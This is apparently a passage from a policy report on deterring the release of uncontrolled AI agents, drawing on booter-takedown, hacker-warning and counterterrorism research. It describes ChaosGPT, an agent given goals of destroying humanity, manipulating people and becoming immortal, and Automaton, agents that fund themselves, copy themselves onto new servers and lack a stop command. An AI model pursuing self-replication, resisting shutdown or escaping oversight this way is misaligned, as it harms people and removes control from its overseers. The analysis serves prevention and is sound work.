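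Hui and colleagues also collected posts from a hacker forum, where at least some users thought about the law. One wrote that the United States couldn't prosecute "some dude in the Philippines" for a worm because the act had been legal there, evidently referring to the ILOVEYOU case. Another recommended using a proxy, a computer that relays traffic, in a country that wouldn't cooperate with the police. Users' estimates of the risk varied widely. One put the chance of a police visit at 10–20% in the United States and 40–50% in Europe, while another wrote that "no one ever gets caught". The researchers chose these posts to illustrate concerns about enforcement, so we can't infer from them how common such concerns were or whether anybody gave up hacking because of them.

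### Arrests, takedowns and advertisements

Some of the best evidence comes from studies of booters, websites that carry out denial-of-service attacks for customers who pay perhaps $10 to $20 a month. Customers need very little skill, and many use the attacks to knock opponents out of online games. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured how the number of attacks changed after police acted against these services.

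The researchers counted attackers' attempts to amplify traffic through decoy computers, and checked the pattern against the running totals that booters displayed on their websites. A statistical model of the period from June 2016 to April 2019 predicted the number of attacks each week from the long-term trend and the time of year. Five periods when attacks fell well below the prediction matched police actions, court cases or the closure of a market.

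Booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, advertised in a section of HackForums, a large hacking forum. The forum's owner closed the section in October 2016 after a phone call with an FBI agent, and attacks were 30% lower for 13 weeks. In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 booter web addresses and announced three arrests, and attacks were 32% lower for ten weeks. When police seized only one large service, Webstresser, in April 2018, attacks fell by 21% for three weeks. But attacks more than doubled in the Netherlands, which the researchers attributed to reprisals against the Dutch police for leading the operation.

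Court cases had no consistent effect on attacks. A British court sentenced the operator of the booter Titaniumstresser to 24 months in April 2017, and the model shows no significant drop afterwards. Attacks fell by 24% for three weeks after a man involved in another service, vDOS, received a suspended sentence. They also fell by 40% for eight weeks around the sentencing of Mirai's co-author for the Rutgers attacks, but other events may have disrupted the market at the time. The harshest of these sentences had the least visible effect, though three cases are too few to prove anything about severity. Collier (2021) later concluded that arresting and sentencing key players had "little lasting effect" on attacks.

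The researchers found the drops first and then matched them to events, which is a weakness in the method. About a dozen arrests, takedowns and court cases took place in less than three years, so a random drop would quite often have fallen close to one. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. The Webstresser takedown, for instance, had clear effects in the United States and Germany but no significant effect in Russia, whose residents had less reason to fear extradition.

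The cheapest measure, an advertising campaign, may have been the most effective. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on Britain stopped growing, while those on the United States grew faster than before. Collier and colleagues think the advertisements discouraged new customers, many of whom believed that using a booter was effectively legal, more than they frightened existing ones. If so, the campaign worked by telling people about the law, and the chance of arrest may have had little effect.

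This comparison covered two countries during one campaign, so something else could have slowed the growth in Britain. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven European campaigns from 2021 and 2022 by comparing changes in attacks where the advertisements ran with changes elsewhere. A later study of booters describes the results as mixed and short-term.

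### Half the market disappears for a day

The later study, *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), covers a much larger police operation. In December 2022, police seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating, and arrested seven people in the United States and Britain. They seized eleven booters in May 2023, nine of them for the second time. The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters, which let people register and then warned them that they were breaking the law.

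Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All eleven from the second wave came back, typically within two days. But the sites that returned after the first wave attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the seized sites had before. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% after the first wave and recovered within about six weeks, while the second wave had no clear effect on it.

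The number of attacks recovered even though the old sites had lost most of their visitors. This suggests that attackers moved to new services or other methods of attack. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited one seized site also visited another, which means many customers already knew of alternatives. Two booters that together reported more than half of all attacks also survived both waves.

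Vu and colleagues found a significant drop in attacks after the first wave of takedowns in all four of their separate data sources. But attacks often fall around Christmas, and two of the sources had also shown a significant drop a year earlier, when there was no takedown. The 20–40% drop is therefore best treated as an upper limit on what the police achieved.

HackForums users also expressed more worry about arrest than they had five years earlier, and fewer claimed that booters were legal. One operator told customers that the business was too risky to continue, and later offered the booter's source code for sale. A small number of people made these comments, and the number of attacks recovered anyway. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that police had seized another 53 web addresses.

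The table compares how long the effects lasted, using figures from Hui and colleagues, Collier and colleagues and Vu and colleagues.

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries enforce the Budapest Convention, 2004–2008 | 11.8% fewer on average | Gap between members and others grew during the study | Deterrence and displacement |
| HackForums closes its booter market, 2016 | 30% fewer | 13 weeks | Customers couldn't easily find a seller |
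| Suspended sentence in the vDOS case, 2017 | 24% fewer | 3 weeks | Deterrence or coincidence |
| British search advertisements, 2017–18 | Growth stopped | 7 or 8 months | New customers learned that attacks were illegal |
| Police seize Webstresser, 2018 | 21% fewer | 3 weeks | Incapacitation |
| Sentencing in the Mirai case and other events, 2018 | 40% fewer | 8 weeks | Unclear |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, 2018 | 32% fewer | 10 weeks | Incapacitation and some deterrence |
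| Police seize 48 booters, 2022 | 20–40% fewer | About 6 weeks | Incapacitation, some deterrence and Christmas |
| Police seize 11 booters, 2023 | No clear change | None | The booters quickly returned |

Even the better results were modest. A 32% reduction lasting ten weeks prevents about as many attacks as usually happen in three weeks, or 6% of a year's total.

Closing a market or seizing a website can also discourage people without frightening them, because it makes a purchase less likely to succeed. This is called deterrence by denial. Even small obstacles can put off many customers. When PayPal stopped handling payments for booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had used it switched to Bitcoin, according to research cited by Collier and colleagues.

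### Warning people who have already broken in

The studies above can't rule out coincidence, because nobody assigned countries or police operations at random. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two randomized experiments. The researchers set up decoy computers, let strangers break into them, and showed a warning banner on only some of them. The first experiment used 86 computers over 131 days and recorded 1,058 intrusions. The second used 502 computers over six months and recorded 3,768.

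The warning banner made intrusions shorter, but it did not make intruders leave immediately or reduce the number of intrusions. For repeated intrusions, this effect was weaker on computers with faster connections, perhaps because those computers were more useful to the intruders. A shorter intrusion isn't necessarily less harmful, since an intruder can copy a password file quickly. The experiments included only people who had already decided to break in, so they can't show whether a warning would have stopped anyone from trying.

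Later experiments gave mixed results. *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) describes one in which a banner saying the computer was under surveillance made intruders less likely to type commands in some circumstances. In another, by Hattie Jones, an appeal to the intruder's conscience reduced the number of commands, but a threat of legal punishment increased it. Some intruders may have taken the threat as a sign that the computer held something valuable, or they may have been checking whether anyone was watching.

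Criminologists distinguish absolute deterrence, where fear of punishment stops a person from offending, from restrictive deterrence, where the person still offends but less often or more carefully. The banner experiments found only restrictive deterrence. This is useful against burglars, who can steal less, but it may be of little use against someone deciding whether to release an AI agent. A person who fears punishment might launch one agent instead of ten, or give it $200 instead of $2,000. They might also hide better, by paying through a stranger's account and deleting the passwords an hour earlier, which would make them harder to find and the agent harder to stop.

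### What virus writers told Sarah Gordon

The security researcher Sarah Gordon began interviewing and surveying virus writers in the early 1990s. In *The Generic Virus Writer* (1994), she described adolescents, college students, employed adults and people who had stopped writing viruses. The younger ones mostly had normal ethical views for their age, and Gordon expected many to lose interest as they grew up. In *Virus Writers: The End of Innocence?* (2000), written after the Melissa virus's author was arrested, she doubted that new laws and prosecutions were having much effect on virus writing.

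Interviews like these help explain motives, but they are weak evidence about deterrence. People who stopped because they were afraid may not want to talk, and those who continue may understate their fear. If many virus writers stop in their twenties anyway, a decline in virus writing after a new law may have little to do with the law.

Ignorance of the law may explain part of Gordon's result. Howell and colleagues cite a 2002 study that found hackers did not know the laws on computer crime. The British advertisements addressed this ignorance, and they seem to have deterred people who had not yet committed such crimes.

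### From repeated attacks to a single release

Booter customers are in some ways easy to deter. They gain little from each attack, and they buy from websites that police can seize. Few seem to take precautions. Only about 2% of visits to seized booters came through known public proxies, and none came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Someone who plans to release an uncontrolled agent may well be more careful.

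Delaying a release also prevents less harm than delaying a booter attack. A teenager who can't find a booter for six weeks will probably never carry out the attack meant to win tonight's game. An experimenter deterred for six weeks can release the same agent in the seventh, and it may then do harm for months. A much longer delay could still help, because an 18-year-old who waits until 21 may lose interest, as Gordon expected of many virus writers. But none of the police operations against booters reduced attacks for nearly that long.

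Displacement could also be a more serious problem with AI agents. The attackers that Hui and colleagues studied seem to have moved to victims in other countries, so a country that enforced the Convention at least protected its own computers. But if a strict law makes a releaser rent servers abroad, the agent can still attack computers in the country that passed the law. A country acting alone could gain almost nothing, even if its law frightened every releaser who lived there into using foreign servers.

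Takedowns could reduce releases of uncontrolled agents only if releasers depend on something that police can take down. There is no known market for releasing such agents comparable to the market for booters. If websites appeared that launched an agent for $20 and deleted the passwords, police could seize them, and the evidence on booters suggests that this would reduce releases for a few weeks at a time. It would not stop people who already had an open-weight model and the software to run it. Warning banners would be even less useful, because the releaser would not be present to see them. Maimon described the intruders in the original experiments as people "sitting in front of a computer" (Roberts, 2014, *Warning computer hackers shortens their intrusion*).

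Of these measures, the advertisements would apply best to AI agents. Some experimenters may not realize that releasing an agent could be a crime, and an advertisement could warn them when they search for how to run one that nobody can shut down. If 1,000 people made such a search in a year and showing each of them a warning cost $5, reaching them all would cost $5,000. However, the British police could state plainly that denial-of-service attacks were illegal, while an American advertisement about releasing an agent would have to say that it might be illegal, depending on what the person intended and what the agent did. A specific offense of knowingly releasing an uncontrolled agent would allow a much clearer warning.

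The research on certainty of punishment probably applies here too, since it covers many kinds of crime and the reasons certainty deters aren't specific to any one of them. It suggests that a government with a limited budget should fund the tracing of agents before it lengthens sentences. But the research mostly concerns people who want to avoid getting caught, and some people who release agents may want the publicity.

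Any of this will be very hard to test on releases themselves. Researchers could detect a 20% fall in booter attacks because there were tens of thousands of attacks a week. Suppose an average of four people a year release uncontrolled agents, each independently of the others. Even if nothing changes, two or fewer will do so in about 24% of years. Seeing only two releases in the year after a country passed a new law would therefore be very weak evidence that the law had worked.

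## Provocateurs and ideologues who may welcome the consequences

The studies in the previous section mostly concern people who wanted to avoid the police. Some people who might release an uncontrolled agent wouldn't mind arrest much, and a few might gain from it. They are probably few, but if one capable agent is enough to cause a disaster, a law that deters everybody else may still fail to prevent one.

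A provocateur or ideologue might release an agent to get attention, demonstrate a danger, serve a cause, or bring about destruction. In the first section's model, a person releases an agent if the benefit exceeds the expected punishment. That model fails in a different way for each of these motives.

People who want attention may get more of it from a trial than from releasing the agent. The deterrence model is wrong for them because it counts a conviction only as a harm to the offender.

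People who release an AI agent to demonstrate a danger may not expect much punishment. Robert Morris and Jan de Wit both said they wanted to show how weak computer security was, and neither went to prison. Deterrence works only if people believe the threat of punishment applies to them, and someone who sees the release as a public service may expect a judge to agree.

Ideologues may take the threat of punishment seriously but care more about something else. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2006) measures a group's motivation by how much it values its political goals over life, liberty, property and social standing. Deterrence requires a sanction large enough to outweigh the benefit of the act, and there may be none for an ideologue who would accept life in prison.

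Someone who wants destruction may expect never to face a court. If they think there is a 90% chance that the agent will bring down the government, they expect punishment only in the other 10% of cases, and an expected cost of $30,000 falls to $3,000. Deterrence depends on what the releaser believes, even if the belief is absurd. Trager and Zagorcheva also point out that deterrence includes the state's promise to leave people alone if they comply. That promise is worthless to someone who wants harm above everything else.

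### When a harsher sentence attracts people

The model can include the benefits of punishment. Let M be the value a person places on the publicity or martyrdom that a conviction brings. With B as the benefit of the release itself, p as the chance of conviction and S as the sanction, the person releases if

B > p × (S − M)

A longer sentence raises S, but it may also raise M, because newspapers give a ten-year sentence more coverage than a fine. The table uses invented figures for someone who values the release at $20,000 and faces a 6% chance of conviction.

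| Sentence | Feels as bad as losing | Value of the publicity | Expected net cost | Does the person release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $500,000 | $100,000 | $24,000 | No |
| 5 years | $900,000 | $600,000 | $18,000 | Yes |
| 10 years | $1,200,000 | $1,400,000 | −$12,000 | Yes |

Here the two-year sentence deters the person, but the five-year sentence doesn't. In general, a harsher sentence weakens deterrence whenever it adds more to M than to S. With the ten-year sentence, the person gains from conviction, so better detective work also weakens deterrence. If it raised the chance of conviction from 6% to 30%, the expected gain would rise from $12,000 to $60,000.

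People in that last position should be easy to recognize, because they would sign their names to the release. Few people seem to do this. The creator of ChaosGPT and the operator of MJ Rathbun both stayed anonymous. They may have wanted attention for their projects, but an alias would let them get it without going to prison. For them, publicity is part of B, and S probably still exceeds M. The ordinary threat may therefore deter many provocateurs, if investigators can find them.

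Governments also have some influence over M. Prosecutors can accept a quiet guilty plea, avoid calling the defendant a mastermind, and charge ordinary fraud where the facts support it. They can't remove publicity altogether, because criminal trials are normally public.

### ChaosGPT

On April 5, 2023, a YouTube channel called ChaosGPT posted a video titled "Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity", according to Know Your Meme. The agent in the video was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model prompt itself repeatedly. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the agent used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's servers.

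ChaosGPT's maker gave it five goals, which Greek Reporter lists as destroying humanity, taking control of the world, causing chaos, manipulating people and becoming immortal. The maker also turned on a continuous mode, in which the program doesn't stop for approval. The program displayed a warning about this mode, and the maker typed "y" to go ahead. The agent looked for information about nuclear weapons, tried to recruit other AI tools and posted on Twitter. Futurism observed that it had evidently failed.

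The motive of ChaosGPT's maker is unclear. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) describes an anonymous YouTuber who wondered whether ChatGPT could destroy humanity, and whose video had over 119,000 views. That sounds like curiosity or showmanship, since someone who really wanted to kill everyone would have had little reason to film the attempt.

ChaosGPT was not an uncontrolled agent in this report's sense. In *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user pointed out that anyone could run such a program on a laptop, and thought it would stop when the laptop was turned off. OpenAI could also have closed the operator's account.

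The maker of ChaosGPT probably committed no crime. Searching the internet and posting tweets is not hacking. Attempted murder requires an intention to kill and a substantial step toward killing, and prosecutors would have struggled to prove either from a YouTube stunt. An offense of knowingly releasing an agent that nobody can stop wouldn't have applied either. As of early December 2026, no charge over ChaosGPT was publicly known.

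### Automaton

Conway Research's Automaton is a more serious attempt to make agents independent. The project's published description, *Automaton*, promises an agent with "no human operator required". When somebody starts the program, it creates a cryptocurrency wallet, and the person enters a name, a first instruction and the creator's address. From then on, the agent decides for itself what to do.

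The agent has to earn enough to cover its running costs. When money runs short, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. If its balance falls further, it does as little as possible while "seeking any path to revenue", and it stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent can rent a new machine, put money in a new wallet, write instructions for a copy of itself and start the copy, which then has to cover its own running costs.

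Conway Research presents this as a kind of liberation, complaining that people have built minds that can think but "have not let them act for themselves". However, it doesn't welcome harm. Every agent carries three laws, which it must pass on to its copies. They forbid it to hurt people, steal, send spam or break into computers, and require it to accept death rather than break the rule against harm. An agent's creator also has the right to inspect every change it makes to its own code.

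COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* doubts that the laws would hold. An agent about to run out of money has a strong incentive to interpret "harm" narrowly, and although it can't edit the file containing the laws, it can edit much of the program around them. COAI Research also notes that the creator may inspect the agent but has no duty to intervene. It thinks current versions probably can't do serious harm.

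Whether an Automaton agent is uncontrolled depends on where it runs. Conway Research lists commands that let creators check an agent's status, read its logs and send it money, but none that stops it. But the agents normally run on Conway Cloud, servers that the project's creator helps provide, so one company could shut down an agent and all its copies there. The agents can also use models such as Claude and GPT-5.2, whose developers could cut them off. Qu and colleagues would not consider such an agent fully independent, because the self-sovereign agents they describe can outlast any single host.

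Publishing Automaton doesn't appear to have broken any law, and no prosecution was publicly known as of early December 2026. The code is lawful to share in most places, and its agents are instructed to obey the law. Someone who starts an agent is in a weaker legal position if it later steals. That person could cite the three laws to deny intending a theft, but a prosecutor or victim could cite the line about "any path to revenue" to argue that the person knew of the risk. The project's license disclaims any warranty to people who use the code, but it wouldn't bind a stranger whose money an agent stole.

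For deterrence, it matters whether people welcome agents' independence or the harm agents might do. People who want agents to be free but don't want them to rob anyone have much in common with a government that wants to prevent robberies. They might accept a rule that allowed independent agents as long as a trustworthy person could still stop them. Someone who sincerely held ChaosGPT's stated goals would share no interest with the government that could support such a compromise.

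### Crackdowns in Northern Ireland and Israel

There are no statistics on ideologues who release AI agents, so the best evidence about committed offenders comes from studies of political violence. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) uses a statistical model to estimate how the risk of another attack changed after each of six British measures against Irish republican violence between 1969 and 1992.

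Three British measures preceded a higher risk of attack, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. Britain interned nearly 2,000 suspects. It later began treating jailed terrorists as ordinary criminals instead of political prisoners, while giving local police more security work. British forces also shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar. Two other measures had no apparent effect.

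Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops in 1972, was the only operation followed by a lower risk of attacks. The troops took back neighborhoods from armed groups, so the operation probably worked at least partly by making attacks harder to organize rather than by frightening people.

The change in prisoners' status shows that treating ideologues as common criminals can give them an opportunity for martyrdom instead of preventing it. In 1981, republican prisoners went on hunger strike to demand political status. Ten died, one of them after winning a seat in Parliament.

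For *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, Dugan and Chenoweth (2012) searched 243,448 Reuters articles for actions by the Israeli government between June 1987 and December 2004, and rated each action on a seven-point scale from full concessions to deadly force. They compared each month's actions with the number of Palestinian attacks in the following month, allowing for attacks in the previous four months. The data included 1,208 attacks.

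Dugan and Chenoweth found that Israeli repressive actions didn't predict fewer attacks in any of the three periods they studied. During the Second Intifada, from 2000 to 2004, each additional repressive action in a month was associated with about 2% more attacks the next month, and ten additional actions with about 23% more. Each additional conciliatory action, such as lifting a curfew or agreeing to talks, was associated with about 5% fewer attacks. In the two earlier periods, a few conciliatory actions were associated with more attacks, and a larger number with fewer. Dugan and Chenoweth suggest that Palestinians may have doubted Israel's sincerity until the gestures accumulated.

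The result about conciliation may not be reliable. Alimi and Maney (2022), in *Rethinking Moving beyond Deterrence*, repeated part of the study using mainly declassified security records and found no support for that result. They argue that governments publicize their concessions and hide their repression, which would distort a count based on news reports. But they examined only 1987 to 1992, and the clearest effect of conciliation came later.

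Both the Northern Irish and the Israeli studies are also hard to interpret because governments tend to crack down when they expect more violence, so attacks might have increased after a crackdown even if it had helped. Other research has found that harsh measures sometimes reduce attacks. Dugan and Chenoweth cite a study of Chechnya in which indiscriminate shelling reduced insurgent attacks by about 24% over three months. They also cite research finding that Israel's demolition of the homes of suicide bombers' families reduced suicide attacks, but that preventive demolitions sharply increased them. The reduction suggests that some people who are willing to die still care about what happens to their families, though it doesn't justify punishing relatives who have done nothing wrong.

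### Hacktivists after the arrests

Hacktivists, who break into or disrupt computers for a political cause, are closer to people who might release an AI agent. The best-known group is Anonymous, which attacked the websites of the Church of Scientology and later of PayPal and Visa. *Behind the Mask* (2020) calls Anonymous unusual in wanting publicity. In 2011 some prominent members formed a smaller group, LulzSec, whose targets included Sony Pictures, and police soon arrested many of them.

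An FBI official claimed that the arrests had a "huge deterrent effect", according to Security Affairs' *The FBI claims to have neutralized Anonymous*. But the FBI also said that large breaches had stopped because the biggest players were gone, which would be incapacitation rather than deterrence. *Cyber Attacks and Public Embarrassment* (2015) supports this explanation, describing how a member known as Sabu organized and led many of the 2011 attacks and how LulzSec had to reinvent itself without him. Sabu had also been secretly helping the FBI, which must have made other members less willing to trust one another.

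The timing doesn't fit either explanation very well. ITPro's *Five reasons hacktivists can’t be stopped* reported over 50 arrests in the year of the LulzSec raids but no effect, since NATO and PayPal had recently been attacked. Singleton (2019) reported IBM figures showing eight publicized Anonymous attacks in 2015 and one in 2018, years after the main arrests. IBM suggested legal deterrence as one cause of the fall. SecurityWeek reported that police had arrested at least 62 hacktivists since 2011, and that a court had sentenced a hacktivist to ten years in prison for attacking two healthcare organizations.

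Better security could also explain the fall in hacktivism. Researchers at Recorded Future thought websites had become harder to break into or knock offline, according to SC Media's *Hacktivism activity and chatter has markedly dropped since 2016*. If so, hacktivists may have lost interest because their attacks no longer worked. The decline wasn't permanent. *Out of the Shadows* (2021) describes a revival of Anonymous on Twitter during the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, though tweeting is much easier than hacking.

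*What drives hacktivism?*, a study of computer science students, also suggests that threats have limited influence on hacktivism. To the researchers' surprise, the expected payoffs predicted an attack better than the risks did. This is fairly weak evidence, because students weighing an imaginary attack may be bolder than people who could really go to prison.

### Making the release fail

Even people who don't fear punishment usually want to achieve something, so convincing them that a release would fail may still deter them. Trager and Zagorcheva think this approach, called deterrence by denial, can work against every kind of terrorist group.

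It is harder to achieve when trying is cheap. Take the first section's ideologue, who would value a successful release at $1 million. Suppose the attempt costs $2,000 in server fees and $15,000 in expected punishment. The ideologue will try if the chance of success, w, satisfies

w × $1,000,000 > $17,000

or w > 1.7%. Defenders would have to make at least 98% of releases fail. If an armed attack that the ideologue valued equally took years of work worth $600,000, a chance of success below 60% would be enough to discourage it.

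Success also means different things to people with different motives. Good network security can frustrate someone who wants destruction, but it does much less against someone who wants attention. ChaosGPT, for example, achieved nothing and still found a large audience. For a person who thinks AI agents deserve freedom, the release succeeds as soon as the agent is running, though defenders could still limit that success by shutting the agent down within hours.

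Kirchofer's *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial* discusses the argument that terrorist groups survive on what their sympathizers regard as successes, which can fall far short of the groups' real aims. Lieberman's *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023?* (2025) warns that combining a strong defense with repeated, limited retaliation can lead the two sides to wear each other down, which helps the weaker one. An agent still running after a year of police raids might look like a victory to its supporters, even if it had only translated documents.

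### Deterring the people around the releaser

A terrorist attack usually needs leaders, financiers, people who arrange travel and housing, and people who carry it out. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that financiers are often less committed than the rest, so a threat may work on them when it wouldn't work on the leader. If an attack requires five helpers and the law independently deters each with a 30% chance, the chance that all five go ahead is

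0.7⁵ = 17%

Legal penalties that deter helpers will prevent few releases, because someone with an open-weight model and a few thousand dollars can release an agent alone.

The law could do more to shorten the time an ideologue's agent runs than to prevent its release. An agent that rents servers needs a host, and it needs donations if it earns too little to cover its server bills. A host such as Conway Cloud would be easy to find and has a business to lose, so a threat of liability could work on it even if the person who started the agent were a fanatic. A legislature could also make it a crime to knowingly fund an agent that nobody can stop, and the risk of a criminal record might deter many sympathizers who would otherwise send $50 for fun.

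Governments can also deter ideologues by threatening their cause instead of threatening them personally. The American and Philippine governments accommodated some of the goals of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the southern Philippines. They then used the threat of withdrawing this accommodation to discourage the group from working with al-Qaida. Similarly, a government might allow experiments with highly independent agents and warn that it would end the experiments if anyone released an uncontrolled agent. People who cared about the experiments would then have a reason to restrain one another. But a lone releaser may not belong to any group, and it would be unfair to punish careful experimenters for a stranger's act.

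### A better alternative

Deterrence policy usually tries to make an offense less attractive, but Dugan and Chenoweth point out that governments can also make the alternative more attractive. If q is the chance of receiving a reward for obeying the law, G is the reward and x is the value of the person's present situation, the expected utility of obeying is

q × U(x + G) + (1 − q) × U(x)

Offering a legal alternative seems most promising for people who want to demonstrate a danger. Suppose a release is worth $20,000 to such a person and the expected punishment is $15,000, for a net gain of $5,000. A government could hold a public competition to show, on an isolated network, how much damage an agent could do. If the person valued a place at $12,000 and had a 50% chance of getting one, the competition would be worth $6,000 to them, so they would prefer it to the release.

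The competition should be open to everyone, because rewarding people who had threatened a release would encourage more threats. In Dugan and Chenoweth's data, concessions to particular terrorists, such as freeing prisoners, generally did less to reduce terrorism than gestures toward Palestinians as a whole.

### Arresting people before they start

Police can prevent harm by arresting someone who doesn't care about punishment at all. They need to learn of the plan in time, though, and the preparation must already be illegal. The September 11 attacks took about five years to prepare, including recruitment, fundraising, visas and flight lessons. If investigators had a 2% chance each month of discovering such a plan, their chance of doing so within five years would be

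1 − 0.98⁶⁰ = 70%

For a release that someone prepares in one weekend, the same monthly rate gives a chance of about 0.1%.

Trager and Zagorcheva also favor punishing the early steps toward an attack. At that stage people are unsure of success, so a milder threat may be enough to stop them. This advantage mostly disappears when somebody can go from idea to release in two days. Making the early steps illegal could also catch many innocent people, because downloading a model, renting a server and opening a wallet are all ordinary activities.

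Early arrest should work best on people who reveal their plans. Someone who wants an audience may announce the release in advance, and a court could treat a dated announcement as strong evidence of intent. But an ideologue who works alone and cares only about freeing the agent has no need to tell anyone.

### Disapproval from the right people

People who aren't deterred by legal punishment may still care what their friends think. Dugan and Chenoweth mention an Armenian terrorist group that reduced its attacks soon after it lost the support of Armenians abroad, and they conclude that even religious groups such as Hamas may be very sensitive to Palestinian opinion. Most of the younger virus writers Sarah Gordon studied had ordinary ethical views, so some of them could presumably feel ashamed.

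Disapproval has an advantage over prison because it doesn't require a conviction. Suppose a releaser posts under an alias that matters to them, and losing their friends' respect would feel as bad as losing $10,000. If there is an 80% chance that those friends learn about the release, the expected loss is $8,000. Adding this to the $15,000 expected punishment in the earlier example gives $23,000, so a release worth $20,000 to them would no longer be worthwhile.

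Disapproval deters a releaser only if it comes from people whose opinion the releaser values. Condemnation from a senator or an AI company could delight a provocateur. Objections from developers of open-source agent software would have more influence, particularly if those developers support independent agents themselves. They would have the least influence on people who have no friends in that community or who enjoy everyone's anger.

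### From armed groups to one person

The evidence from political violence that applies best to AI agents concerns how governments can provoke people. Internment turned families and neighbors who had done nothing wrong against the government, and a broad crackdown on AI could do the same. Prosecuting the few people who knowingly release uncontrolled agents would probably upset hardly anyone else, but banning every open-weight model would affect many students, researchers and hobbyists, some of whom might come to see releasing an agent as a protest.

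The evidence about what reduces violence transfers less well to people who release AI agents. The IRA and Hamas needed recruits, money, safe houses and a sympathetic public, and each of these gave governments something to threaten or win over. A person releasing an agent alone may need none of them. The studies also measure changes in the number of attacks by movements that carried out hundreds. A 24% fall is a real success against such a movement, but the same fall in agent releases would be much less reassuring if one of the remaining agents could cause a catastrophe.

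Hacktivism is a better comparison because it is cheap, remote and often anonymous. But even LulzSec depended on a few skilled people who had to find and trust one another, and arrests removed skills that the remaining members lacked. An AI agent can now supply many of those skills. The hacker whose agents broke into more than 100 companies' websites in 2026 needed little money and gave the agents only brief instructions. An ideologue with the same tools wouldn't need a skilled collaborator like LulzSec's Sabu, so police couldn't disrupt the attack by arresting one.
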